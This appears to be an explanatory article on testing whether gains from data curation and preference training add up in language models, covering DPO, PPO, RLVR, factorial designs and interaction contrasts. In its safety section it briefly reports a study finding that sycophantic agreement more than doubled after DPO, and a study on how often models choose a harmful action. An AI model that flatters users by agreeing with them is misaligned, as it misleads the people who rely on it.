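# Testing whether gains from data curation and preference training add up in language models

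## Data curation, preference training and the question of whether their gains add

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers train it in stages to make it a useful assistant, and at each stage they can improve the result by changing the data or the way the model learns from it. Data curation changes the data by choosing, filtering, rewriting or mixing the training examples. Preference training changes how the model learns by training it to favour the better of two or more responses. Papers often report a gain from one or the other, each measured from its own starting point, so a developer who wants both still has to find out whether the gains add up.

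### The training stages and their data

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds the network trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), mostly from web pages, and adjusts its parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to each token that comes next. Many developers finish with midtraining, a shorter run on better or more specialised text. The resulting base model can continue a document but does not reliably answer a request.

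Supervised finetuning (SFT) supplies prompts with example responses, and the model learns to imitate the responses. Preference training then supplies, for each prompt, a response to favour and a response to avoid. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the developer provides prompts without model answers. The model writes its own attempts, a program checks them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. According to Ai2's *Tülu 3* announcement of November 2024, RLVR keeps the objective of older reinforcement learning methods but puts a verification function where they had a learned reward model. (Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its models together with their data and code.)

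This order is common but not fixed. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that Apertus 1.5 8B goes through reinforcement learning before preference training, and that one branch of Ai2's Olmo 3 applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT.

Curation can act at every stage, though it involves different work each time. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe the whole chain for a 7-billion-parameter model that reasons step by step before it answers:

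| Stage | What enters | Examples of curation |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and midtraining | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens of selected text and 50 billion more to teach the handling of long documents | Removing duplicates, setting the proportions of sources, repeating higher-quality text |
| SFT | About 2.27 million prompts with worked responses | Discarding unfinished reasoning, repetitive text and code that fails its tests |
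| Preference training | About 200,000 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response | Picking the models that write the two responses, filtering the chosen ones |
| RLVR | About 105,000 prompts, most with checkable answers | Dropping prompts that the model already solves in more than 62.5 percent of attempts |

In SFT, the response itself has to be worth imitating, but in preference training the contrast between the two responses matters more, so a mediocre response can be useful if the other one is clearly worse. Ettinger and colleagues found that further SFT on responses from a larger model, Qwen3 32B, made their model worse. When they paired the same kind of response with much weaker ones from Qwen3 0.6B and used the pairs for preference training, the model improved.

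Other developers build their pairs by rating responses. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) did this in *Tülu 3*, which describes a recipe that starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. They sampled responses from four models per prompt and had GPT-4o score each one from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. They used the response with the highest mean score as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the lower-scoring responses. They also included on-policy data, meaning responses from the model they were about to train. So a "preference training" result always reflects both a method and a particular set of curated pairs.

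### How DPO and PPO use preferences

The older method of preference training has two steps. The developer first trains a reward model, a separate network that learns from the pairs to give preferred responses higher scores. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the initial SFT model. The penalty matters because the reward model is only accurate on text similar to its training data.

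Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the usual algorithm for the second step. In each round, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of tokens that led to better scores than expected and lowers that of the others. Large updates can badly degrade a model. To limit them, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced a simple method that compares each token's new probability with its old one and clips the ratio to a narrow interval around 1, so that pushing the ratio further does not improve the training objective. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clipping as a low-compute approximation to a strict limit on how much the model may change in one update.

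Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without both the reward model and the writing of new responses during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same goal of high reward with little drift and showed that a developer can pursue it by minimising a single loss on a fixed set of pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

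Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of such triples. The model in training, with parameters $\theta$, assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to response $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model. So $h(y)$ is positive when training has made $y$ more likely than it was under the reference, and negative when it has made $y$ less likely. The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the reference, $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

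At the first step the two models are identical, so $h$ is 0 for both responses and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)$, about 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, with $\beta = 0.1$, the expression inside $\sigma$ becomes 0.139 and the loss falls to about 0.626. The loss depends only on the difference between the two values of $h$, so it can fall even while both responses become less likely, provided the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor.

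Rafailov and colleagues also showed that a preference pair changes the model's parameters more when the model's current ranking disagrees more strongly with the label. This makes sense when the label is right, but a wrong label will strongly push a model that ranks the pair correctly in the wrong direction. That is one reason to curate preference pairs rather than just collect more. The curation recipe in *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) therefore removes every pair in which a reward model scores the chosen response below the rejected one, and also filters for quality and task type.

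### Benchmark scores, ablations and random seeds

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The score is often the percentage of correct answers but can also be a win rate against another model's responses. Developers commonly report an average over several benchmarks. Lambert and colleagues average twelve with equal weight, so a 4-point gain in their average could mean 4 points on every benchmark, or 48 points on one and nothing on the rest. Two changes with equal average gains may therefore have improved different skills.

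Researchers measure what a component contributes by running an ablation, in which they retrain the model with that component removed or replaced, hold everything else fixed, and compare the scores. *When Data is the Algorithm* combines a filter for incoherent pairs with filters for quality and task, and tests versions with some of these steps missing. Versions without the incoherence filter generally beat a version with only that filter, from which the paper concludes that the filter is important but not the main driver. This kind of ablation measures a component's effect alongside the components left in place, and does not show what its effect would be in a different recipe.

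Chance also affects the comparison. A random seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, such as the order in which training examples arrive. Changing only the seed changes the finished model's score, sometimes by more than 2 points. Lambert and colleagues got averages from 70.0 to 72.6 in three SFT runs of their 70-billion-parameter model. A 2-point gain between a single pair of runs at that size could therefore come from the seed alone.

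### Four points, eight points and both together

Suppose a model trained without data filtering or preference training scores 60 percent on a benchmark of 1,000 questions. Pretraining it on filtered data raises the score by 4 points, to 64. Keeping the original data and adding preference training instead raises the score by 8 points, to 68. What will the model score with both?

The combined score would be 72, a gain of 12, if the two changes repaired different errors. For example, the filter might remove pages full of false claims, so that the model gets 40 more factual questions right, while preference training might teach it to follow the requested format, so that the marking program accepts 80 answers it had rejected. These errors don't overlap, so the combined model gains 120 answers. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* (2026) gives a mathematical reason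 to have the two phases fix different errors. In its model, examples from later training help most where pretraining left a deficit, so the best examples are those the pretrained model finds hard. However, the analysis concerns the best allocation in a simplified setting, and a developer who adds a standard preference dataset to a standard filter has no assurance of getting close to it.

The gain will be smaller than 12 if the two changes correct the same errors. Suppose that filtering mainly reduced rambling, and that annotators also marked rambling responses as the worse of each pair. If all 40 questions that filtering corrects are among the 80 that preference training corrects, the combined model still scores 68 and filtering has added nothing. If only half of the 40 are shared, it scores 70. Overlap is plausible because some training methods select data as they go. *Is it RL or Data?*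 (2026) states a hypothesis of this sort, fixed before any training run, about GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several attempts at a prompt (here eight) with their average. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the prompt, so GRPO in effect trains only on prompts of intermediate difficulty. The hypothesis is that ordinary finetuning on prompts chosen by that criterion would recover a substantial part of GRPO's advantage. If so, a developer who has already curated for difficulty should expect less from switching to reinforcement learning.

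The gain will be larger than 12 if one change prepares the model for the other. Preference training mostly works with responses the model can already produce or nearly produce. A base model that has seen too little mathematics may write eight bad proofs out of eight, and training it to prefer the best of them then teaches it little. If the filter lets more mathematical text through, the same preference pairs might correct 110 answers instead of 80, and the combined score would be 75. Ettinger and colleagues make a similar claim about two later stages, writing that their preference data "primes the model for effective reinforcement learning". But a model given both stages may score higher only because preference training raised its starting point, with reinforcement learning adding no more than it would have anyway. The claim holds only if reinforcement learning adds more after preference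 training than it does without it.

This count of errors simplifies real training. Each change also makes some previously correct answers wrong, and several mechanisms can operate at once on different benchmarks. The filter could even remove text that preference training depends on, and then using both might produce a worse model than preference training alone.

Evidence from a related problem suggests that no answer is safe to assume. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, trained small language models with selected combinations of five changes to the architecture and the optimiser. The larger gains mostly combined. But one change, a gate on the attention layers offset by narrowing other layers, lowered the prediction error by 0.019 nats (the unit of that error) when added alone to the baseline, and made almost no difference on average across the tested combinations.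 None of the five changes was a data filter or a form of preference training, so the study doesn't show what would happen in the invented case. It does show that a change that improves a plain baseline can add very little to a fuller recipe.

### Why the answer matters

The first reason is the compute required. A developer who changes the pretraining data has to pretrain again to see the full effect, whereas testing new preference pairs only requires rerunning the later stages. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days for pretraining and its follow-up stages and about 9 for post-training, on a cluster of 1,024 processors. In the invented case, if the gains overlap completely, the developer would repeat pretraining for a filter that adds nothing once preference training is in place. If the filter instead prepares the model for preference training, a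 developer who tests the filter alone, sees a gain of 4 points and drops it would give up 7 points.

Two methods can both be worth keeping even when their gains overlap. Ai2 found that RLVR produced larger gains when it started from the SFT model than from the DPO model, but the best final models had gone through DPO before RLVR.

The second reason concerns safety, where people want to know what made a model behave well. A high average score is little help with this. Lambert and colleagues report that the overall score of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 rose from 60.6 after SFT to 64.7 after DPO, while its average on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 87.2. The SFT model was safer on these tests, but someone who looked only at the finished model might well credit its safety to preference training.

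The harm from a preference-training method can also depend on the pairs used for training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophantic agreement, in which a model agrees with its user to please them, more than doubled in Olmo 3 7B after DPO. The rate was lower when the model was trained only on pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged than when it was trained only on pairs that matched a strong model's response with a weak one's.

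The effects of pretraining text can also persist through post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) applied the same SFT and DPO to models pretrained on different text about AI systems. The models still differed afterward in how often they chose a harmful action, though by less than before. A developer who reuses one model's preference training on another can therefore count on the same safety gain only if that gain does not depend on the first model's pretraining data.

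## The two-by-two design and the interaction term

To find out whether two gains add, a developer has to score four models: one with neither change, one with only the data filter, one with only preference training, and one with both. Statisticians call this a two-by-two design. The filter and preference training are its factors, each with two settings (absent and present), and each combination of settings is a cell. Below, $Y$ stands for a cell's score. The first subscript gives the setting of the filter and the second that of preference training, with 0 for absent and 1 for present. Suppose the four models answer these percentages of a benchmark's questions correctly:

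| | No preference training | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| **Original data** | $Y_{00} = 50$ | $Y_{01} = 58$ |
| **Filtered data** | $Y_{10} = 54$ | $Y_{11} = 60$ |

Filtering alone adds 4 points and preference training alone adds 8. The combined model would score 62 if these gains were additive, but it scores 60.

### Simple effects, main effects and the interaction contrast

The filter's effect depends on whether the model also gets preference training. The filter adds 4 points without preference training (54 − 50) and 2 points with it (60 − 58). These differences are the filter's simple effects. The simple effects of preference training are 8 points on the original data and 6 on the filtered data.

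The interaction contrast is the gain from one factor when the other is present, minus its gain when the other is absent:

$$I = (Y_{11}-Y_{01})-(Y_{10}-Y_{00}) = Y_{11}-Y_{10}-Y_{01}+Y_{00}$$

Here $I$ = 60 − 54 − 58 + 50 = −2. The filter adds 2 fewer points when preference training is present, and preference training adds 2 fewer points when the data are filtered. These two differences are always equal because they come from the same four scores, so $I$ cannot show which component is reducing the other's gain. The gains are additive when $I$ is zero. When $I$ is positive, each component adds more alongside the other than it does alone.

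A main effect is the average of a factor's two simple effects, which is 3 points for the filter and 7 for preference training. The two main effects sum to 10 points, the full improvement from 50 to 60. This would be true for any four scores, so it is not evidence of additivity. The test for additivity is whether the full improvement equals the sum of the gains from each method alone over the baseline, which here is 12 points.

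### Fisher, Yates and the case against one factor at a time

The design comes from agriculture. In *Complex Experiments*, Yates (1935) compares two old fertiliser trials at Rothamsted Experimental Station in England, where he worked as a statistician. In the Broadbalk wheat trial, the estimated effect of any one mineral salt depended mostly on the difference between a single pair of plots. In the Hoosfield barley trial, laid out in 1852, strips of mineral treatments crossed strips of nitrogen treatments, so each comparison used nearly the whole field. The yields also showed how each fertiliser performed with and without the others. But differences in the soil could still distort the Hoosfield comparisons. Later experimenters addressed this problem by repeating a few simple comparisons many times, and tended to stop testing treatments in combination.

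Ronald Fisher, who joined Rothamsted in 1919, brought back the testing of combinations. Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments" by R.A. Fisher*, says that Fisher's 1923 paper with W. A. Mackenzie contains the first published analysis of variance table, which separates main effects from interactions. In 1926 Rothamsted's director, John Russell, advised investigators that "only one question should be asked at a time". Fisher (1926), in *The arrangement of field experiments*, called that view "wholly mistaken". He wrote that Nature "will best respond to a logical and carefully thought out questionnaire", and that a single question often cannot be answered until the experimenter has also investigated some other topic. Speed notes that Fisher could not then have pointed to any experiment successfully designed and analysed along these lines. Wishart (1938), in *Field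 experiments of factorial design*, dates the first trial of three fertilisers at two levels each to 1928, at Woburn.

Yates illustrated this argument with two imaginary experimenters working on a crop new to the country. One tests fertilisers on a single variety, and the other tests varieties at a single level of fertiliser. After three years, the second finds that a different variety is clearly better, and the first can only assume that it responds to nitrogen as the old one did. The variety results have the same weakness, because they come from a level of fertiliser that nobody now recommends. Growing every variety at every level of nitrogen would have shown whether the varieties responded differently. A language-model developer has the same problem if one team tests filters on models without preference training while another tests preference methods on models trained on unfiltered data.

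Yates adds that a crop variety's main advantage may be how well it responds to heavy fertiliser, so that at the usual levels it yields about the same as other varieties. Similarly, a data filter that mainly prepares a model for preference training could show little benefit when tested without that training.

Fisher also claimed that the larger experiment is more efficient. Suppose a developer can train twelve models. If the developer varies one factor at a time, four models are baselines, four get the filter and four get preference training, so each effect rests on a comparison of four models with four. In a two-by-two design with three models per cell, every model counts in both comparisons, so each main effect rests on a comparison of six models with six. Yates worked out a similar case for three fertilisers on 54 plots. Even after allowing for the factorial layout having twice the variance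 per plot, he found it 50 percent more efficient on the main effects than three separate experiments.

The saving applies to main effects. If the components interact and the developer wants to know what the filter does in models with preference training, the factorial design compares only three models with three, fewer than an experiment devoted to that question would. Yates accepted this smaller comparison because the experimenter has avoided a false conclusion about the other setting. Walker (1938), in *Factorial Designs in Agricultural Experiments*, gives another reason to accept it: a conclusion has a "wider inductive basis" when the other factors varied during the experiment than when they stayed constant.

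### The interaction as a regression coefficient

Researchers often estimate these quantities with a regression, and the coefficients they report depend on how they code the settings. Let $F$ be 1 for a model trained on filtered data and 0 otherwise, and let $P$ be 1 for a model with preference training and 0 otherwise. The four scores then satisfy

$$Y = 50 + 4F + 8P - 2FP$$

When both variables are 0, the equation gives the baseline. The coefficient of $F$ is the filter's simple effect in models without preference training, because the last term disappears when $P$ is 0. The product $FP$ equals 1 only in the cell with both components, so its coefficient, $I$, is the actual 60 minus the additive prediction of 62.

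The other common coding uses −1 for absent and +1 for present. With lower-case letters for these variables, the same scores give

$$Y = 55.5 + 1.5f + 3.5p - 0.5fp$$

The constant is now the mean of the four cells. Moving from absent to present changes $f$ by two units, so its coefficient is half the filter's main effect of 3. The coefficient of the product is $I/4$. Substituting $f = 2F-1$ and $p = 2P-1$ shows where the four comes from, since

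$$fp = 4FP - 2F - 2P + 1$$

The coefficient of $FP$ is therefore four times that of $fp$, or −2. The same substitution gives the coefficient of $F$ as 2 × 1.5 − 2 × (−0.5) = 4.

A paper may call either 4 or 1.5 the "main effect" of the filter. Part of the difference comes from units, since adding the filter moves the −1/+1 variable by two units and a coefficient of 1.5 therefore means an effect of 3 points. The remaining 1-point difference arises because the 0/1 coefficient describes the filter without preference training, whereas the −1/+1 coefficient averages over models with and without it. If $I$ were zero, the first coefficient would be exactly twice the second. The 0/1 coefficient of 4 does not, by itself, show how the filter affects models with preference training.

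Yates used a third convention and defined the interaction as half the contrast, which would be −1 here. He did this because it gives the main effects and the interaction equal precision, and because adding the interaction to the main effect, or subtracting it, gives the simple effects. The simple effects of curation are then 3 − (−1) = 4 without preference training and 3 + (−1) = 2 with it. So −2, −1 and −0.5 can all describe the same four models, and a reader has to know the convention before comparing interactions across papers.

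Leaving out the product term can hide an interaction that is small compared with the range of scores but large compared with the effect a developer has to decide about. The best-fitting additive equation predicts 50.5, 53.5, 57.5 and 60.5, within half a point of every score. This would look like an excellent fit on a plot, even though the filter raises the score half as much with preference training as without it.

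### What common ablations identify

Published comparisons usually contain only some of the four cells. The table shows what each would report for the invented models:

| Comparison | Points from the filter | Points from preference training | Cell not used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one component to the baseline | 4 | 8 | Both |
| Leave one component out of the full recipe | 2 | 6 | Neither |
| Stage by stage, filter first | 4 | 6 | Preference training only |
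| Stage by stage, preference training first | 2 | 8 | Filter only |
| Average over the two orders | 3 | 7 | None |

Adding the filter to the baseline gains 4 points, and removing it from the full recipe loses 2. Both figures are correct, and the second minus the first is the interaction, $I = -2$. But a paper that reports only one kind of comparison has trained only three of the four models, and $I$ could take any value depending on the missing score. In the stage-by-stage table that starts with the filter, the scores rise from 50 to 54 to 60. If preference training alone would have scored 56, the gains add. If it would have scored 53, the interaction is +3. Sometimes a paper contains all four scores but doesn't report the interaction, for example when it lists each component's gain over the baseline and also gives the score of the full recipe. A reader can then calculate $I$.

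"First" in the stage-by-stage rows refers to the order in which the table lists the components. Pretraining comes before preference training, so a stage-by-stage account of one recipe normally lists the filter first. In the invented example, that order makes the filter look twice as valuable as a removal test would.

Yates gives real data in which a leave-one-out comparison would have misled. Peas at Biggleswade received nitrogen, potash, both or neither, and the total yields of six plots were, in pounds:

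| | No nitrogen | Nitrogen |
|---|---|---|
| **No potash** | 317.3 | 365.1 |
| **Potash** | 307.5 | 327.1 |

Nitrogen added 47.8 pounds without potash but 19.6 with it, so the contrast is −28.2. Yates imagines an experimenter who tests nitrogen only on plots that have potash, and potash only on plots that have nitrogen, which are the two removal tests from the full recipe. The experimenter would rightly conclude that potash does harm, since omitting it raises the yield by 38 pounds. But they would also dismiss nitrogen as trivial, although it adds more than twice as much without potash. A developer who runs leave-one-out ablations on a recipe and then removes the worst component can misjudge the remaining components in the same way, because their effects were measured with that component in place.

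Both main effects were larger than variation between plots could easily explain, but the interaction was not, so it might have been chance. Yates thought that in such a case the average response is still the best estimate unless a series of experiments shows the same interaction. *Inference from Randomized (Factorial) Experiments* (Bailey, 2017) quotes a harsher view from Oscar Kempthorne, that testing main effects in the presence of interaction, without further information, is "an exercise in fatuity". The two disagree less than this suggests, because once an interaction was established, Yates too wanted each factor's response with and without the other. In the invented example, the filter's main effect of 3 is not the difference between any two models in the table. It would suit a developer who did not yet know whether preference training would follow and thought both possibilities equally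 likely. A developer who had already decided would need the filter's effect for that choice, which is either 4 or 2.

Agreement between add-one and leave-one-out figures establishes additivity only when the recipe has two components. Suppose a recipe includes RLVR as well as the filter and preference training. Removing the filter from the full recipe measures its effect with both later stages present. The gap between that loss and the filter's gain over the baseline is the sum of the filter's interaction with preference training, its interaction with RLVR, and the three-way interaction. If these are −2, +2 and 0, the gap is zero even though the filter interacts with both stages.

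### Averaging over orders

Since the credit each stage gets depends on the order, one remedy is to average it over all orders. The result is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. The filter gets 4 points when it comes first and 2 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 3. Preference training gets (8 + 6)/2 = 7. With two components, these values equal the main effects. They sum to the total gain of 10 and do not depend on which component is listed first.

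They do not reveal whether the components interact. In all three of the following cases the filter receives 3 points and preference training 7:

| Neither | Filter only | Preference training only | Both | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 54 | 58 | 60 | −2 |
| 50 | 53 | 57 | 60 | 0 |
| 50 | 52 | 56 | 60 | +2 |

Each component's Shapley value is its gain over the baseline when used alone, plus half of $I$. This adjustment subtracts one point from each component's gain in the first case and adds one in the last, so the filter's Shapley value is 3 in both. But if a recipe already includes preference training, adding the filter gains 2 points in the first case and 4 in the last. A developer deciding whether to pay for the filter in such a recipe needs to know this difference, which the Shapley values hide. Calculating them requires all four scores, so reporting only the Shapley values leaves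 out information that was already available.

### Additivity and three claims that resemble it

Two improvements can both help without their gains adding up, though people sometimes say they "stack" when they mean only that both help. In the invented models, all four simple effects are positive, but the combined gain is less than the sum of the separate gains. Effects can also be additive when one component hurts. In the second row below, the filter lowers the score by 3 points with or without preference training, so $I$ is zero.

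| Neither | Filter only | Preference training only | Both | $I$ | Do both components help in both settings? | Is the combination best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 54 | 58 | 60 | −2 | Yes | Yes |
| 50 | 47 | 58 | 55 | 0 | No | No |
| 50 | 54 | 58 | 56 | −6 | No | No |

The first two rows also show that whether the gains are additive is a different question from whether the combination is best. Bailey describes an experiment meant to find the best of sixteen treatment combinations, and argues that its factorial structure is irrelevant to that purpose because the experimenter is just picking among sixteen treatments. A developer who has already trained all four models can likewise release the best one without calculating any contrast. The contrast is useful for predicting how a model that hasn't been trained yet will perform, or for deciding which component deserves more work.

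The third row is a crossover interaction. The filter gains 4 points without preference training and loses 2 with it, so whether the filter helps depends on preference training. Its main effect is still positive, at 1 point, so a developer who kept every component with a positive main effect would release the model that scores 56 instead of the one that scores 58. Preference training gains 8 points on the original data and 2 on the filtered data, so it does not cross over in this row. A crossover is also stronger evidence than other interactions in one respect, because it remains under any change of measurement scale that keeps the scores in the same order.

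A third confusion concerns components that affect different benchmarks. Suppose the scores of 50, 54, 58 and 60 are averages of a test of factual knowledge and a test of following instructions:

| | Neither | Filter only | Preference training only | Both | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 40 | 48 | 40 | 44 | −4 |
| Following instructions | 60 | 60 | 76 | 76 | 0 |
| Average | 50 | 54 | 58 | 60 | −2 |

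Used alone, the filter improves only factual knowledge, and preference training improves only instruction following. When the two are combined, preference training removes half of the filter's gain in factual knowledge, although it had no effect on factual knowledge with the original data. A developer who had seen only the first three models would reasonably expect the average to reach 62. The gains would add up if each component left the other's benchmark unchanged, both with and without the other component, and only testing the fourth model can show this. Gains can also add up on a single benchmark if the two components correct different questions.

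### Interaction and mechanism

A contrast of −2 measures a departure from additivity, which is a convention. Yates warned that the additive law "has been provisionally imposed by the statistician" and is not inherent in the data. Speed reports that Fisher and Mackenzie also tried a multiplicative model on their potato data. Switching to a multiplicative scale can change the size of an interaction and even its sign.

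Even on an agreed scale, the contrast does not identify a mechanism. If the four models differ only in the two components, apart from chance, then the shortfall is a real consequence of combining them. Quite different processes could still lie behind it. Say the benchmark has 1,000 questions, so that the models answer 500, 540, 580 and 600 correctly. Three accounts fit these totals:

- The two components correct 20 of the same questions.
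- They correct entirely different questions, but the combination spoils 20 answers that the other three models all get right.
- All 40 questions that the filter corrects are among the 80 that preference training corrects, and the filtered data also allow preference training to correct 20 new ones.

In the first account the components partly duplicate each other, in the second they interfere, and in the third they duplicate each other heavily but also help each other somewhat. The developer can tell these patterns apart by comparing the four models' answers question by question. If the components interfere, for example, there will be 20 questions that only the combined model gets wrong.

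A contrast of zero is ambiguous in the same way. If the two components had 20 corrections in common, and combining them also corrected 20 questions that neither corrects alone, the fourth model would answer 620 questions correctly and the gains would look additive.

Comparing answers does not show what caused the pattern. Suppose the developer suspects that the filter and the preference pairs both work by discouraging rambling. The developer can test this by replacing the pairs whose rejected response rambles with pairs of similar quality that differ in other ways, then repeating preference training on both the original and the filtered models. If this overlap caused the shortfall, the new interaction contrast should be closer to zero.

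## Defining the factors when one training stage feeds the next

Each training stage starts from the model that the previous stage produced, and often uses data which that model wrote. Changing the SFT data therefore changes the inputs to preference training, even if the developer runs the same code afterwards. This means the stages cannot be treated as separate factors the way nitrogen and potash can in a fertiliser trial, where spreading one does not change the composition of the other.

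Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, measured how much an earlier stage can affect the next. They used on-policy distillation, in which a larger teacher model gives feedback on every token of a smaller student's own responses. Without preparation, the student peaked at 33.6 percent accuracy. A short SFT stage beforehand raised the peak to 35.4 percent. RLVR beforehand improved the student's starting accuracy to 38.5 percent, but distillation then lowered it to 28.4 percent.

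### Three experiments under one name

A question such as "does better data add to preference training?" can refer to at least three experiments:

| Experiment | Data factor | Training factor | What the interaction contrast measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT curation | SFT examples curated or not | Preference training present or absent | How much SFT curation changes the gain from preference training |
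| Pair filtering | Preference pairs filtered or not | DPO or PPO | How much the choice of algorithm changes the gain from filtering |
| Pretraining filter | Pretraining text filtered or not | Preference training present or absent | How much the pretraining filter changes the gain from preference training |

A result from one of these experiments does not carry over to the others. Curated SFT examples and preference pairs can both teach the model how to phrase an answer, so their gains could easily overlap. A pretraining filter is applied several stages before preference training, and the SFT in between may erase part of its effect, as may have happened in Tice and colleagues' models.

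The pair-filtering experiment compares DPO with PPO because a model without preference training uses no pairs, which would leave the data factor undefined. Tanaka (2023), in *edibble*, a paper on software for planning experiments, discusses the agricultural equivalent, where the amount of fertiliser has no meaning on a plot that receives none. *hassediagrams* (2025) calls two factors fully crossed when every level of each occurs with every level of the other. A pair filter and the presence of preference training cannot be fully crossed because the filter's settings exist only where preference training is present. This is closer to what *From design of experiments to analysis of variance of multivariate data* (2026) calls a nested factor.

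A researcher could fill both "no preference training" cells with the score of the same SFT model. Suppose that model scores 50, DPO on unfiltered pairs raises it to 58, and DPO on filtered pairs raises it to 60. The contrast is then (60 − 58) − (50 − 50) = 2, which is just the filter's effect under DPO. If the two settings are DPO and PPO instead, each of the four cells has its own trained model. The contrast then shows whether filtering helps more under one algorithm, but not whether filtering and preference training add up, because every cell includes preference training.

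### Preference pairs held fixed or generated anew

Generating and judging on-policy pairs throughout training takes substantial resources. Some developers instead generate one batch before DPO begins, an alternative that *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes. Because that batch comes from the SFT model, curating the SFT data changes the responses in the pairs used for DPO.

The developer can let this happen or prevent it. Let $S_0$ be the SFT model trained on the original data and $S_1$ the one trained on curated data. Let $D_0$ and $D_1$ be the preference pairs sampled from these two models, with the same prompts and the same judge. $Y(S)$ is an SFT model's score, and $Y(S, D)$ is its score after DPO on the pairs $D$. If both models train on $D_0$, the contrast is

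$$I_{\text{fixed}} = [Y(S_1,D_0)-Y(S_1)]-[Y(S_0,D_0)-Y(S_0)]$$

If each model trains on its own pairs, it is

$$I_{\text{regen}} = [Y(S_1,D_1)-Y(S_1)]-[Y(S_0,D_0)-Y(S_0)]$$

These are different estimands, meaning quantities that an experiment is designed to estimate. Suppose DPO raises $S_0$ from 50 to 58, while $S_1$ starts at 54 and reaches 60 with the old pairs or 63 with new ones. Then $I_{\text{fixed}}$ is −2 and $I_{\text{regen}}$ is +1. Their difference, $Y(S_1,D_1)-Y(S_1,D_0)$, is the 3 points that the curated model gains from training on its own pairs instead of the old ones. A developer who trains all five models can report both contrasts.

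A developer who will use the same downloaded preference dataset regardless of the SFT data needs the fixed contrast. So does a researcher asking whether SFT curation changes how much a model learns from a given set of pairs. A developer whose recipe samples new pairs every time needs the regenerated contrast, because it includes everything that will change when the SFT data change.

The fixed contrast can mislead because $D_0$ is on-policy for $S_0$ but not for $S_1$. A negative value may mean only that the pairs suit $S_0$ better than $S_1$. One remedy is to take both responses in each pair from outside sources. *DCRM* (2025) describes datasets that pair responses from two different people or models without regard to the model in training. Such datasets favour neither SFT model by design, but the result applies to the dataset used and may not hold for on-policy pairs.

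Regenerating the preference pairs also has a problem, because it changes the model and its data together. The curated model's responses might be so similar that the judge rarely finds a clear winner. The model would then train on fewer or noisier pairs, and researchers could not tell from the contrast alone that this was the cause.

A model's own responses are not always the better source of preference data, either. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, compared them with the ready-made responses in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and labeled both with the same reward model. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one round of DPO raised the win rate by 9.5 points with the model's own responses and by 3.1 points with the ready-made ones. For Zephyr-7B, the gains were 5.6 and 12.7 points, respectively. Lambert and colleagues found that including their model's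 own responses helped, but the Zephyr result shows that developers cannot count on this.

It is sometimes unclear which effect a published result measures. In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) trained a model to find security flaws in code. DPO scored 34.9 percent higher, in relative terms, when it started from an SFT checkpoint trained for five passes through the data rather than one. They sampled their DPO pairs from the SFT model, but do not state in the main text whether they drew new pairs for each checkpoint. The improvement could therefore come from a better starting model, better pairs or both.

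Preference training still differs between $S_0$ and $S_1$ when they share the same pairs. In DPO, each serves as its own reference model. In PPO, the developer can fix the prompts and the reward model, but not the responses, which the model generates during training.

### One learning rate or a tuned rate for each cell

The learning rate controls how much each update changes the model, and the best value depends on the data. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 125-million-parameter models on DCLM, a pretraining dataset, and on a version of it with stricter removal of duplicates. The original DCLM gave better validation loss and benchmark results at the lower of two similar learning rates, but the stricter version did better at the slightly higher rate.

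The same sensitivity could change an interaction. In this invented example, the developer tries two learning rates for DPO:

| | Original SFT data | Curated SFT data |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 50 | 54 |
| SFT, then DPO at the lower rate | 58 | 60 |
| SFT, then DPO at the higher rate | 55 | 62 |

The contrast is −2 if both DPO cells use the lower rate and +3 if both use the higher rate. If each cell uses its better rate, the scores are 58 and 62 and the contrast is zero.

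With a common learning rate, the cells differ only in the two factors. This approach also needs fewer runs, and it matches the situation of someone who puts a new dataset into an existing recipe without changing anything else. However, developers often inherit the rate from earlier work on the original data, where it may be close to ideal. The curated cell then runs at a less suitable rate, which makes curation appear to interfere with DPO.

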